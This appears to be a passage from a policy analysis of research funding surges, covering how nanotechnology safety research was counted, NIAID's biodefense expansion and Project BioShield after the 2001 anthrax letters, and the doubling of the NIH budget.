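At the time of the hearing, people disagreed about how far the existing budget fell short of 10% because they disagreed about what it contained. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) is the fullest check. Its auditors reviewed all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in fiscal year 2006. These agencies accounted for 96% of the reported safety money, so the review covered nearly all of that funding. The auditors independently read abstracts and grant applications to judge whether each project was mainly about risk. They discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and sometimes changed their judgments.

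They found that 22 of the 119 projects (18%) were not primarily about the risks of nanotechnology. These projects accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million. Many of them used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, for instance with better water filters or sensors for toxic gas in workplaces. Such research may be good for health and the environment, but it doesn't show whether nanomaterials are dangerous.

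The National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded 20 of the 22 projects that failed the test. Those 20 made up 30% of its safety list by number and by value. At the other four agencies, 2 of 53 projects failed. NSF also accounted for over half of the reported safety money, so the way it classified projects had a large effect on the national total.

Until 2004, the budget categories included one for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. A new scheme dropped that category in 2005 while some of its projects were still running, and program managers put them under safety because they could find no closer category. GAO did not accuse anyone of padding the figures, and projects can evidently be relabeled without any intent to mislead.

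The count also left out relevant work whose main purpose wasn't safety. While developing ways to deliver drugs with nanoparticles, NIH learned how toxic the particles are and whether they build up in the body.

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reached a much lower figure from a different list of projects. In February 2008 the government published a safety strategy naming 246 projects from 2006, which it valued at $68 million. That was far above the $37.7 million in the budget report, apparently because the strategy included research with only some bearing on safety. Maynard, chief science adviser to the center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told the House science committee that only 62 of the 246 projects, worth about $12.8 million, were "highly relevant" to risk (Maynard 2008, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*).

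The Wilson Center's figures for highly relevant research also varied. *Nanotech Safety Needs Specific Government Risk Research Strategy and Funding* gives the center's earlier estimate of $11 million a year. When the strategy came out, the center's David Rejeski put the highly relevant share at 40% of the projects, according to *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008). Maynard's figures two months later work out to 25%. The center's inventory, which included projects the government had overlooked, raised the highly relevant total to $20.4 million.

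All these figures describe the same fiscal year:

| Count for fiscal year 2006 | Safety research ($m) | Rough share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government strategy, any relevance | 68 | 5% |
| Budget report, primary purpose | 37.7 | 3% |
| GAO, after removing 22 projects (five agencies) | 30.5 | 2% |
| Wilson Center, highly or substantially relevant, government list | 28.9 | 2% |
| Wilson Center, highly relevant, government list | 12.8 | 1% |
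| Wilson Center, highly or substantially relevant, own inventory | 37.8 | 3% |
| Wilson Center, highly relevant, own inventory | 20.4 | 2% |

The largest total is more than five times the smallest. The Wilson Center's broader measure, applied to its own inventory, comes within $100,000 of the official budget figure, though the two may not cover the same projects. A critic could cite 1% as evidence that the government was neglecting safety, and an official could cite 5% in response.

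The choice of count also affected a comparison that Maynard stressed, between $13 million of highly relevant research in the United States and $24 million in Europe. Using the center's own inventory would have raised the American figure to about $20 million. The European figure came from a published list, which may also have had omissions.

GAO's count seems the most trustworthy measure of how much research was intended to address safety, since the auditors saw the grant documents and had no stake in the size of the budget, whereas the Wilson Center was campaigning for at least $50 million a year of targeted research. But the Wilson Center also considered whether a project would help anyone assess a risk, which GAO did not, and a study with a sincere safety purpose can still be of little help to a regulator.

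The National Research Council, which gives the government independent scientific advice, largely agreed with the critics. Its December 2008 review found that the government's document lacked the basic elements of a strategy, such as clear goals and a plan for reaching them, and that the list of projects overstated how much risk research was under way. In January 2012 the council published its own research strategy. Maynard sat on the committee that wrote it, so the two sets of criticism are not fully independent. The committee wanted separate management and budgets for promoting nanotechnology and for studying its risks. Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1975 for much the same reason.

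In a May 2012 report, GAO repeated its check on 236 projects from fiscal year 2010 at seven agencies. It could not clearly class 43 of them, again 18%, as mainly about risk. The test was slightly different, since in 2008 the auditors had decided that projects were not primarily about risk, and now they said only that it wasn't clear. NSF officials said they counted projects with some relevance to safety, regardless of the official definition. The FDA counted all its nanotechnology research, including work on whether drugs are effective. GAO had asked for better guidance in 2008, and the White House science office had agreed to look into it, but four years later the office had issued none.

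The agencies reported different kinds of funding figures. White House budget officials believed the yearly figures showed budget authority, the amounts agencies were allowed to commit, but most of the agencies told GAO they had reported obligations, the amounts they had committed.

### What a set-aside can and can't secure

The one clear benefit of the genome set-aside was steady funding. ELSI's funding rose with the genome budget, and it continued after the man who announced it had left and for decades after the sequence was complete. The nanotechnology safety budget had no legal minimum, and it shrank while the wider program grew. These are only two programs, and they differ in many other ways, but the mechanism is plausible. When the law sets a minimum share for safety research, anyone who wants to cut that research has to cut the technology program too or change the law. But if Congress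 halves the whole program, a fixed share also halves, even if the danger has grown.

A minimum share does not by itself ensure that the research addresses the most urgent questions. In 2007 a group of federal agencies ranked the most urgent safety questions about nanomaterials. GAO compared this ranking with the 2006 projects and found that 3 of the 25 environmental projects addressed the top-ranked question, while 11 addressed the fourth. The comparison is a little harsh because the agencies had chosen the projects before the ranking existed, but no one had the authority to move money afterwards either. In 2012 GAO found that the initiative's new strategy still set no measurable targets or deadlines and did not adequately estimate what the research would cost.

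The influence of safety research depends on people and legal powers that research funding can't provide. NIOSH used studies of inhaled particles to recommend workplace exposure limits for nanoscale titanium dioxide in 2011 and for carbon nanotubes in 2013, though employers are free to ignore them. Other regulators lacked the means to act, and more toxicity studies would not have changed that. The Environmental Protection Agency required companies to report chemicals they made above a certain quantity, and nanomaterials could fall below it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had no authority to approve products before they went on sale.

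A required minimum can also encourage agencies to label other research as safety research. If Congress had imposed the 10% share in 2006, agencies reporting $37.7 million would have needed roughly another $90 million, and the easiest way to find it would have been to relabel research they were already funding. Counting everything with some relevance to safety would have raised the total to $68 million without any new spending. Relabeling was less of a risk for ELSI because mapping a chromosome is easy to distinguish from studying insurance law. AI safety is closer to nanotechnology, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its commercial value. Biodefense programs that also serve ordinary medicine have the same ambiguity.

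Publishing the list of projects makes relabeling easier to catch. The Wilson Center could challenge the $68 million figure because the government had named the 246 projects behind it. But the government had not given the cost of each project, so the center had to estimate how much of the money funded research on risk.

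## Biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001

Anthrax spores sent in letters through the US mail, the first postmarked September 18, 2001, infected 22 people and killed five. In response, the government gave the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that studies infections, about $1.5 billion for biodefense in fiscal year 2003. It also created Project BioShield, a promise to buy up to $5.6 billion of drugs, vaccines and other medical protection over ten years. NIAID had to commit most of its money within months, while BioShield had committed less than half of its after more than seven years.

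### From the postmark to the budget

President Bush signed the first emergency spending law on January 10, 2002 (NIH, *Biodefense Microbiology Meeting*, 2005), less than four months after the first letters were postmarked. But little of the early money went to research. NIH had $274 million for bioterrorism in fiscal year 2002, including $183 million for research, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*.

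The large sum first appeared in President Bush's February 2002 budget request, which included $1.748 billion for NIH's bioterrorism work: $977 million for research, $521 million for buildings and security, and $250 million to buy anthrax vaccine. Fauci (2002), NIAID's director, noted in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* that the proposed increase for NIAID was the largest for any single institute in NIH's history. In June, Bush signed a bioterrorism act that authorized a range of programs.

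Congress had not passed the 2003 budget when the fiscal year began in October. In December, Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* reported that NIH had been "awarded" $1.75 billion, the amount requested. Agres's *US biodefense budget* reported that researchers and officials at a conference on the 2003 biodefense money were still waiting for Congress to act. The appropriation became law on February 20, 2003, seventeen months after the first anthrax letters were postmarked.

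The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Project grants pay for particular pieces of research, mostly at universities.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense ($m) | Rest of NIAID ($m) | Biodefense project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
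| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 (estimate) | 3,280 (estimate) |

The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for biodefense buildings, which was in a separate NIH account. Adding it brings the total to $1.53 billion, about $1.3 billion more than in 2002. NIAID described the $1.5 billion as new money, but it was nearly the whole biodefense budget for the year.

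NIAID's increase was part of a much wider rise in federal spending on civilian biodefense, from about $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. The total for 2001 to 2004 was roughly $14.5 billion, so spending averaged about $4.7 billion a year from 2002 to 2004. Much of the jump in 2005 probably came from BioShield, since $2.5 billion of its funding became available that year.

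### How NIAID committed the money

The 2003 appropriation became law with little more than seven months of the fiscal year left, and NIAID had to commit most of the money in that time. It could do so because it had started preparing a year earlier.

In February 2002, NIAID convened a panel of outside experts to set research priorities for anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulism, tularemia and viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. It published a research agenda based on the panel's advice, then used it to call for proposals. NIAID (2003) counted more than 50 biodefense initiatives in fiscal years 2002 and 2003. About three-quarters were new, and the rest were large expansions of existing contracts. Applications to NIAID rose by 30% over the same period.

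Project grants made up only $205 million of the $1,162 million in 2003. NIAID used contracts for more specific tasks. In September 2002, for example, it hired the British company Avecia and the California company VaxGen to make small batches of a new anthrax vaccine for testing. In February 2003, it hired two more companies to do the same for a safer smallpox vaccine. It also enlarged its network of vaccine trial centers by about 60%, which was quicker than building a new one.

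More of the money went to large awards for groups of universities. NIAID announced a competition for regional research centers in August 2002 and chose eight of them in September 2003, at the end of the fiscal year. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reported that the center led by the University of Texas Medical Branch brought together 22 institutions and expected about $48 million over four and a half years. It had $4.25 million confirmed for the first six months.

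Building laboratories took longer. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* reported that by 2004 NIAID had funded two national and nine regional high-security laboratories. The number of regional laboratories eventually reached 13, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*. The national laboratory in Galveston, Texas, opened in 2008. The Boston laboratory faced lawsuits and local opposition, and its scientists could not begin work with the most dangerous germs until 2018, about fifteen years after the award.

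NIAID's staff also grew later than its budget. The institute's budget documents show 1,387 full-time posts in fiscal year 2003 and 1,572 in 2004. Its total budget had risen by 54% in 2003, so for most of a year about the same number of people handled the larger budget.

Some scientists doubted that a small field could use so much money well. Richard Ebright, a chemistry professor at Rutgers University, told Government Executive in 2002 that much of the money would go to research that had failed to win grants under the previous standards. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of two US researchers known to have worked on proteins from the actual smallpox virus before the attacks, said NIAID had rejected her application. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins, expected many newcomers to contribute little and leave, and a few good scientists to stay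 for their whole careers.

NIAID turned down most applications for biodefense money in fiscal year 2004. It funded 25.9% of them, compared with 23.5% of other applications. The similar rates are only weak evidence about quality, because the biodefense applicants may have been weaker as a group.

Congress later tried to speed up the process with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which allowed NIAID to use a shortened review for awards of up to $1.5 million. NIAID had used it for only 56 grants and 5 contracts by the end of 2009, according to the 2011 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Grants normally took 9 to 18 months to fund. The shortened review at first cut this to between 3 and 9 months, but the four grants of 2009 took 18 to 20 months. The shortened review did not yet exist during the surge of 2003, so NIAID owed its speed that year mainly to its existing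 reviewers and applicants and to a year of planning.

### Who paid for the anthrax vaccine

The extra money did not prevent a budget shortfall in 2003. Congress removed the $250 million the president had requested for anthrax vaccine. Miller reports in *NIAID's Pother Over Procurement* that Fauci blamed a misunderstanding about the word "procurement". NIH had never bought medicines in bulk, and Congress did not want it to start.

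The administration still expected NIAID to pay for developing the vaccine and obtaining 25 million doses. In May 2003 the senators in charge of NIH's appropriations warned the White House budget office not to use that year's money for the vaccine until they had discussed it. On July 2 the budget office sent them a plan to take the money from other NIAID research, as The Scientist's *Vaccine deal turnaround* reported.

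Fauci called the order "an unfunded mandate". He spread the cost, by then $233 million, over two years. Half of the 2003 share would come from biodefense and half from AIDS and other research, while all of the 2004 share would come from biodefense. If the two shares were equal, research outside biodefense lost about $58 million. To find the money, NIAID cut six months from grants it funded that year, so a five-year grant would last four and a half years.

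AIDS researchers protested, and two members of Congress took up their complaint. Biodefense researchers had their funding periods shortened too. Alex Strongin, who led a team working on drugs against anthrax toxin, had asked for five years of funding. The reviewers allowed four, and NIAID then cut another six months.

### The open letter of 2005

Ebright organized *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, the NIH director, which *Science* published on March 4, 2005, under the names of Altman, Bassler and colleagues. The 758 signers had all received NIH grants or reviewed applications in bacteriology and mycology (the study of fungi), according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They argued that biodefense was drawing money and people away from research that mattered more for public health.

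Their evidence was a count of grants in NIH's public database:

| Subject of the grants | Fiscal years 1996–2000 | Fiscal year 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | Fifteenfold |
| Harmless bacteria used as models | 490 | 289 | −41% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% |

NIAID published a point-by-point reply on March 17. The institute said the signers had counted only grants reviewed by four study sections, the panels of scientists who rank applications, when up to 30 panels reviewed research on how bacteria work. It also objected to searching the database by keyword, since a grant summary can mention plague even if the grant is for other research. It pointed out that the second period was eight months shorter than the first.

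The difference in period length explains only part of the decline. At the same monthly rate, a full five years would have produced about 333 grants on model bacteria and 527 on other microbes, which are smaller declines of 32% and 16%.

NIAID concluded that biodefense had not diverted money from other research and would not do so. Its best evidence was that its spending outside biodefense rose by more than half between 2000 and 2005, and that the number of its project grants outside biodefense kept rising until 2003. NIAID attributed the slight drop in grants after that to rising costs per grant and a flattening budget. But the claim that biodefense had not diverted money is hard to reconcile with Fauci's earlier statement that the 2003 vaccine bill would be paid partly with money from AIDS and other research.

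Another 77 scientists, all on NIH's staff, joined the criticism (Miller, *NIH scientists criticize agency*), and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers. For a meeting on May 3, NIH (2005) counted the awards that came through the disputed panels. Awards reviewed by the four standing panels fell 46% between 2000 and 2004, from 222 to 119, which looks even worse than the signers' figures. But NIH had moved many applications to temporary panels attached to the standing ones. With those included, awards fell only 12%, from 276 to 242. Neither count separates biodefense from other grants, so awards for other work could have fallen further.

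Nearly all of the 12% fall was in microbial physiology and genetics, where awards dropped from 119 to 86. NIAID accounted for only 5 of the 33 lost awards, while the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds most of this basic research, accounted for 18. The signers were right that this kind of science was shrinking, but most of the loss happened outside NIAID, which had received the biodefense money. NIH blamed the end of the period in which Congress had doubled the agency's budget.

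### What counted as biodefense

The two sides also disagreed because "biodefense" covered a lot of ordinary medicine. NIAID's list of priority germs had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the bacteria behind common food poisoning as well as anthrax and smallpox. NIAID intended this breadth. La Montagne and Fauci (2002), its two most senior officials, had written that its program would extend beyond the most feared weapons.

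NIAID cited the overlap in its defense. It said that between 2000 and 2004 its funding for outside research grew by 270% for salmonella and 560% for shigella (a cause of dysentery), and that much of the growth came from biodefense money. It did not give the starting amounts in dollars, so readers could not tell how large the increases were.

Relabeling existing research also accounted for some of the growth in biodefense grants. Before 2003, general microbiology money paid for studies of anthrax and plague. Biodefense money then took over many of them, which freed general money for other grants. Nanotechnology officials similarly inflated their safety figures by including research with other aims. In NIAID's case, the overlap benefited patients with ordinary infections, but it makes it impossible to tell from the budget how much protection against an attack cost.

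### More laboratories, more people with access

Ebright also warned in 2002 that giving more institutions and more trained people access to dangerous germs would raise the chance of an accidental or deliberate release. The anthrax letters themselves may have been a deliberate release of this kind. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory had mailed them, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

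The new buildings were mostly for work at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola, and scientists there usually work in sealed suits with their own air supply.

In 2007 GAO told Congress that the number of high-security laboratories was growing quickly. None of the twelve federal agencies it had surveyed was responsible for tracking the total, and no one was responsible for judging the combined risk. GAO described a case at Texas A&M University, where a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in 2006 and the university failed to report it to federal officials until 2007. In 2009 GAO recommended that the White House put one body in charge of assessing how many of these laboratories the country needed and how to oversee them.

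GAO's findings support Ebright's concern but don't show how great the danger was. Calculating an accident rate requires a count of laboratories and reliable reports of accidents, and the government had neither. NIAID had funded much of the construction before anyone had assessed the national need for it.

### Project BioShield

NIAID researchers could find a promising vaccine, but a company still had to develop and manufacture it. Companies saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product that nobody would buy unless there was an attack. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush proposed that the government guarantee a market.

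Congress appropriated $5.593 billion for biodefense in a law enacted on October 1, 2003, two years after the letters. It did not finish writing the rules for the money until the Project BioShield Act, which became law on July 21, 2004. The appropriation covered ten years, which is unusual. Officials could commit up to $890 million in the first year and a total of $3.4 billion by September 2008, and the rest became available after that.

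Under the guarantee, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery, fixing the quantity and price. It paid only when the company delivered a product that met the requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Project BioShield*, the contract removed the risk that a finished product would have no buyer, but the company still bore all the risk that development would fail.

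Each purchase needed several approvals. The Department of Homeland Security had to determine that a germ, chemical or radioactive material was a threat to national security. HHS then had to assess the medical need and decide what to buy, and the White House budget office had to approve the purchase. Homeland Security completed four threat determinations around the time of the 2004 act, then none until September 2006, when it issued nine at once.

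HHS signed contracts much more slowly than Congress had planned:

| Date | Total committed, excluding canceled contracts ($bn) | Share of the original $5.593bn |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 1.45 | 26% |
| May 2011 | 2.56 | 46% |
| End of fiscal year 2013 | 3.31 | 59% |

BioShield took more than seven and a half years to commit half of its original appropriation. The yearly limits allowed HHS to commit 61% by September 2008, so they do not explain the delay. Contracts averaged $330 million a year, while Congress had provided for $560 million. The official records were also confusing. Budget documents showed all of the first year's money as obligated in fiscal year 2004, but HHS did not announce its first BioShield contract until November 2004, after that fiscal year had ended.

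Congress took back or redirected the other $2.291 billion, about 41% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014):

| Use | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|
| Developing drugs and vaccines against the same threats | 1,825 |
| Basic research at NIAID | 304 |
| Preparing for pandemic influenza | 137 |
| Rescissions | 25 |

"Diverted" fairly describes the flu money and arguably the NIAID money. It is misleading for the largest item, because companies needed help with development before they had anything to sell to BioShield. Still, each transfer weakened the promise to suppliers by leaving less money for finished products. Companies valued a sum fixed ten years ahead because it helped them persuade investors, but Congress could easily use a large unspent balance for something else.

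### The VaxGen contract

BioShield's first contract was the largest it awarded and its worst failure. The government already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, but it dated from 1970 and required six injections over 18 months. HHS wanted a vaccine made from a single purified protein of the anthrax bacterium, produced by genetic engineering. On November 4, 2004, it ordered 75 million doses from VaxGen for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose. The order would have covered 25 million people at three doses each.

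VaxGen was a small company with financial problems, and its earlier attempts to develop products had failed. HHS replied to critics that VaxGen had won an open competition after a thorough technical and business review. The contract required the first deliveries by the end of 2006 and the last by the end of 2007. This schedule left little time for setbacks because the vaccine still needed substantial testing.

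Technical problems delayed the work. VaxGen blamed changes in the government's requirements, while HHS at first described the delays as a normal part of drug development. In November 2006 the FDA stopped the company from starting its next clinical trial because it doubted whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage. HHS canceled the contract in December, when VaxGen missed the deadline for the trial.

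GAO reviewed the failure in 2007 and faulted both HHS and VaxGen. HHS had signed the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage, and it had no criteria for judging whether a product was mature enough to buy. VaxGen had accepted a schedule it was unlikely to meet, with too little expertise and few ways to raise more money. Neither knew at the outset what data the FDA would require before doctors could use the vaccine in an emergency.

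Because payment depended on delivery, the government lost only about $2 million, which VaxGen had spent on security improvements that HHS required. The larger loss was two years without a new vaccine. In the meantime, HHS bought the old one from another company at $24.27 a dose, about twice the price VaxGen had agreed to, and eventually committed $700 million for nearly 29 million doses. The protein vaccine never reached the market. In July 2023, almost 22 years after the letters, the FDA approved a different anthrax vaccine, which adds an immune-boosting ingredient to the old one.

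### The founding of BARDA

The funding gap between NIAID and BioShield was now clear. NIAID mostly paid for early research, and BioShield paid for finished products. A small company had to pay for the expensive years of development in between, including large trials and building a factory, mostly with its own money.

On December 19, 2006, the same week HHS canceled the VaxGen contract, Bush signed a law to fill this gap. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) within HHS. BARDA could pay companies directly for late-stage development of products that were not yet ready for a purchase contract. The law also allowed BioShield to pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. Both changes moved more of the risk of failure from companies to the government. Milestone payments might have kept VaxGen alive, but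 the government could also have lost far more than $2 million.

HHS gave BARDA's duties to an existing office, which critics had blamed for BioShield's problems, and planned to rename the office. Congress paid for this work with money transferred from BioShield until fiscal year 2014, when it began funding both programs through the annual budget. BARDA later became one of the government's main buyers of Covid-19 vaccines.

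BioShield's later funding was less secure. In 2013 Congress authorized $2.8 billion over five years, the same yearly rate as before, but appropriated only $255 million for the first year. In 2019 it authorized $7.1 billion over ten years, but it has not yet appropriated this money, according to *Project Bioshield* from ASPR, the HHS preparedness agency that includes BARDA.

### What BioShield delivered

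ASPR counts 29 projects supported by BioShield, 23 of which have put products in the national stockpile, and 25 products with FDA approval or a license. An approval rate near 86% would be extraordinary for new drugs, but ASPR is counting its own program's results, and its total mixes very different achievements.

Some products were on the market before BioShield bought them, such as the old anthrax vaccine and a children's form of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. Others were existing drugs that needed approval for a new use, such as treating radiation sickness. ASPR also counts products that received development money from elsewhere in BARDA, so BioShield was only partly responsible for them.

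A harder test is to look only at products that had no FDA approval when BioShield first ordered them. By 2014 there had been six, including VaxGen's vaccine. The other five all succeeded eventually:

| Product | First BioShield contract | FDA approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raxibacumab (anthrax antibody) | June 2006 | December 2012 | 6.5 years |
| Botulism antitoxin | June 2006 | March 2013 | 6.8 years |
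| Anthrax immune globulin (antibodies from vaccinated people) | July 2006 | March 2015 | 8.7 years |
| Safer smallpox vaccine | June 2007 | September 2019 | 12.3 years |
| Smallpox antiviral (tecovirimat) | May 2011 | July 2018 | 7.2 years |

Five out of six is still a very good record, though officials had picked products that were already partway through development. The times also leave out earlier work. NIAID began paying for work on the safer smallpox vaccine in February 2003, more than sixteen years before its approval. The original act required HHS to expect approval within eight years, and two of the five took longer. The act also let the government stockpile unapproved products, and the health secretary could permit their use in an emergency.

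In 2014, BioShield's contracts covered only five of the 14 threats on the official list: anthrax, smallpox, botulism, nerve agents and radiation. About three-quarters of the money went to anthrax and smallpox. The program has since added products against Ebola, burns and drug-resistant infections.

Most of the stockpile was bought for attacks that have never happened, but the safer smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease. US clinics gave more than a million doses during the 2022 mpox outbreak. By then most of the doses from the early contracts had expired, and officials had to wait for new supplies while the disease spread.

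## The doubling of the NIH budget and the stimulus grants of 2009

Congress doubled the whole NIH budget between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, and the biodefense surge of 2003 made up about a third of the final year's increase. Growth then almost stopped. In February 2009 Congress gave NIH another $10.4 billion through the economic stimulus law, and NIH had less than 20 months to commit it.

NIH counted applications and awards throughout both surges, so its records are unusually good evidence of absorptive capacity.

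### Five years of growth and then a plateau

Members of both parties pressed for the doubling in the late 1990s, when the federal budget was moving into surplus. No accident or epidemic prompted it. It began under President Clinton and was completed under President Bush. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), which adjusts for inflation with a price index for biomedical research.

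| Fiscal year | NIH budget ($bn) | Change on previous year | Budget in 2024 prices ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | 3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | 2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | 2.2% | 46.1 |
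| 2008 | 29.6 | 1.5% | 44.7 |
| 2009 (without stimulus) | 30.5 | 3.2% | 44.8 |
| 2015 | 30.3 | 0.6% | 39.0 |

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) treated the NIH doubling as a warning to physicists and chemists, whose funding President Bush had also proposed to double. They wrote that the decline after 2003 had undone much of the increase. That seems too strong for the period they studied. On the figures above, NIH had lost about a fifth of its real gain by 2007, and it didn't lose half until the following decade. In 2007 it could still buy about 54% more research than in 1998. Yet scientists were already describing a disaster by then, so the loss of money can't be the whole explanation.

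### Applications, awards and careers

The standard NIH grant, known as the R01, pays for a project led by one scientist and a small team. For most academic biologists it decides whether they can run a laboratory of their own. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for R01s and equivalent grants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientists seeking a first grant** | | | |
| Applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
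| Awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| **Previously funded scientists** | | | |
| Applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget doubled, the number of these awards rose by only 18%, partly because grants got bigger. The average award for a new project grew from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, a rise of about 30% after adjusting for inflation in research costs. In 2006 NIH had more than twice its 1998 budget but made fewer of these awards than in 1998.

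Scientists also had to apply more times to win a grant. The share of new proposals funded on their first submission fell from 17% in 2003 to 8% in 2006. Other applicants had to answer the reviewers' objections and apply again, which could delay a project by about a year.

The average age of first-time grant holders rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The share of R01s going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. The doubling did not cause this trend, which began long before, but five years of plentiful money did not reverse it.

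Postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary jobs under a senior scientist, do much of the work in a biology laboratory. Their number in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, compared with 13% for senior life-science faculty, a smaller gap than the usual story of the doubling suggests. Most of the imbalance predated the doubling. Biology had about one postdoc for every two tenured faculty members in 1987, and about three for every four by 1999. In the 1970s around three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group of the 2000s could expect an academic research position.

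Universities and their academic medical centers also expanded, and many of the centers hired young researchers on "soft money", meaning their salaries depended on winning grants. A university that had built laboratories and staffed them this way needed more NIH money every year just to stay the same size.

### How a plateau can leave researchers worse off

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with the accelerator model, which economists developed to show why investment in factories swings more sharply than sales. They write it as

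$$K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + I_t$$

where $K_t$ is the number of working researchers in year $t$, $\delta$ is the share who leave each year and $I_t$ is the number of new researchers who enter. In a stable field, new entrants only replace the people who leave.

Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers, 5% of whom leave each year, creating 50 openings. If the government funds growth to 1,500 researchers over five years, the field has to hire about 160 people a year. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year to replace leavers, so openings fall by more than half even though nobody has cut the budget. If the same growth were spread over ten years, the field would hire about 112 people a year, and openings would later fall by only a third.

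The length of training makes this worse. A student who starts a doctorate after seeing 160 openings a year will be looking for a job when the number has fallen to 75. Suppose the budget then shrinks by a tenth over three years, roughly as NIH's did in real terms after 2004. If the field reduces its numbers only by hiring less, it can hire about 22 people a year, fewer than half as many as before the surge. Established scientists mostly keep their jobs, so the cuts hurt people who entered the field because of the boom.

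Rapid expansion is also disruptive in itself. Setting up a laboratory disrupts the work around it, and Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than the number of laboratories set up at once. If it rises with the square of that number, opening five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of disruption, whereas opening one a year for five years causes a total of 5. They cite several studies which found such disruption to be high for research compared with other investment, but they did not measure it for NIH. Their preference for a slow, steady increase also depends on waiting doing no great harm. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter essay on the same work in Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. An approaching danger would be an obvious case.

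As success rates fell, scientists whose laboratories would close without a grant applied more often. The average successful new project took 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Each extra proposal takes time from research and adds to reviewers' work. Freeman and Van Reenen worried that lower success rates would also lead scientists to choose safer topics, which are easier to get past a review panel.

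Their own data suggest that repeat proposals were only part of the pressure. Between 2003 and 2006, applications rose by 18% and the number of individual applicants rose by 15%, so most of the increase came from more people applying in a given year. The new laboratories had produced more competitors for grants, although some of the additional applicants were presumably trying again after a rejection the year before.

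NIH's own laboratories shrank too, losing 9% of their lead scientists.

### Whether the money went into pay

Funding that exceeds a field's absorptive capacity can also raise scientists' pay without producing much more research. Training a scientist takes years, so a government that suddenly wants more research may have to bid for the scientists who already exist.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this by comparing federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers between 1968 and 1994, a period that included several rises and falls in defense budgets. The wage data came from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Pay rose significantly when spending did, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil and chemical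 engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such gain, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). This contrast suggests that a general boom doesn't explain the rise, since it would have raised everyone's pay.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research funding might be 30% to 50% too high. If an earlier study estimated that a dollar of funding produced a dollar of extra research, the corrected figure would be between 67 and 77 cents. Forbes ASAP wrote that "most of the money" went to higher salaries, a much larger effect than Goolsbee's correction implies. Goolsbee also pointed out that companies without federal money have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research.

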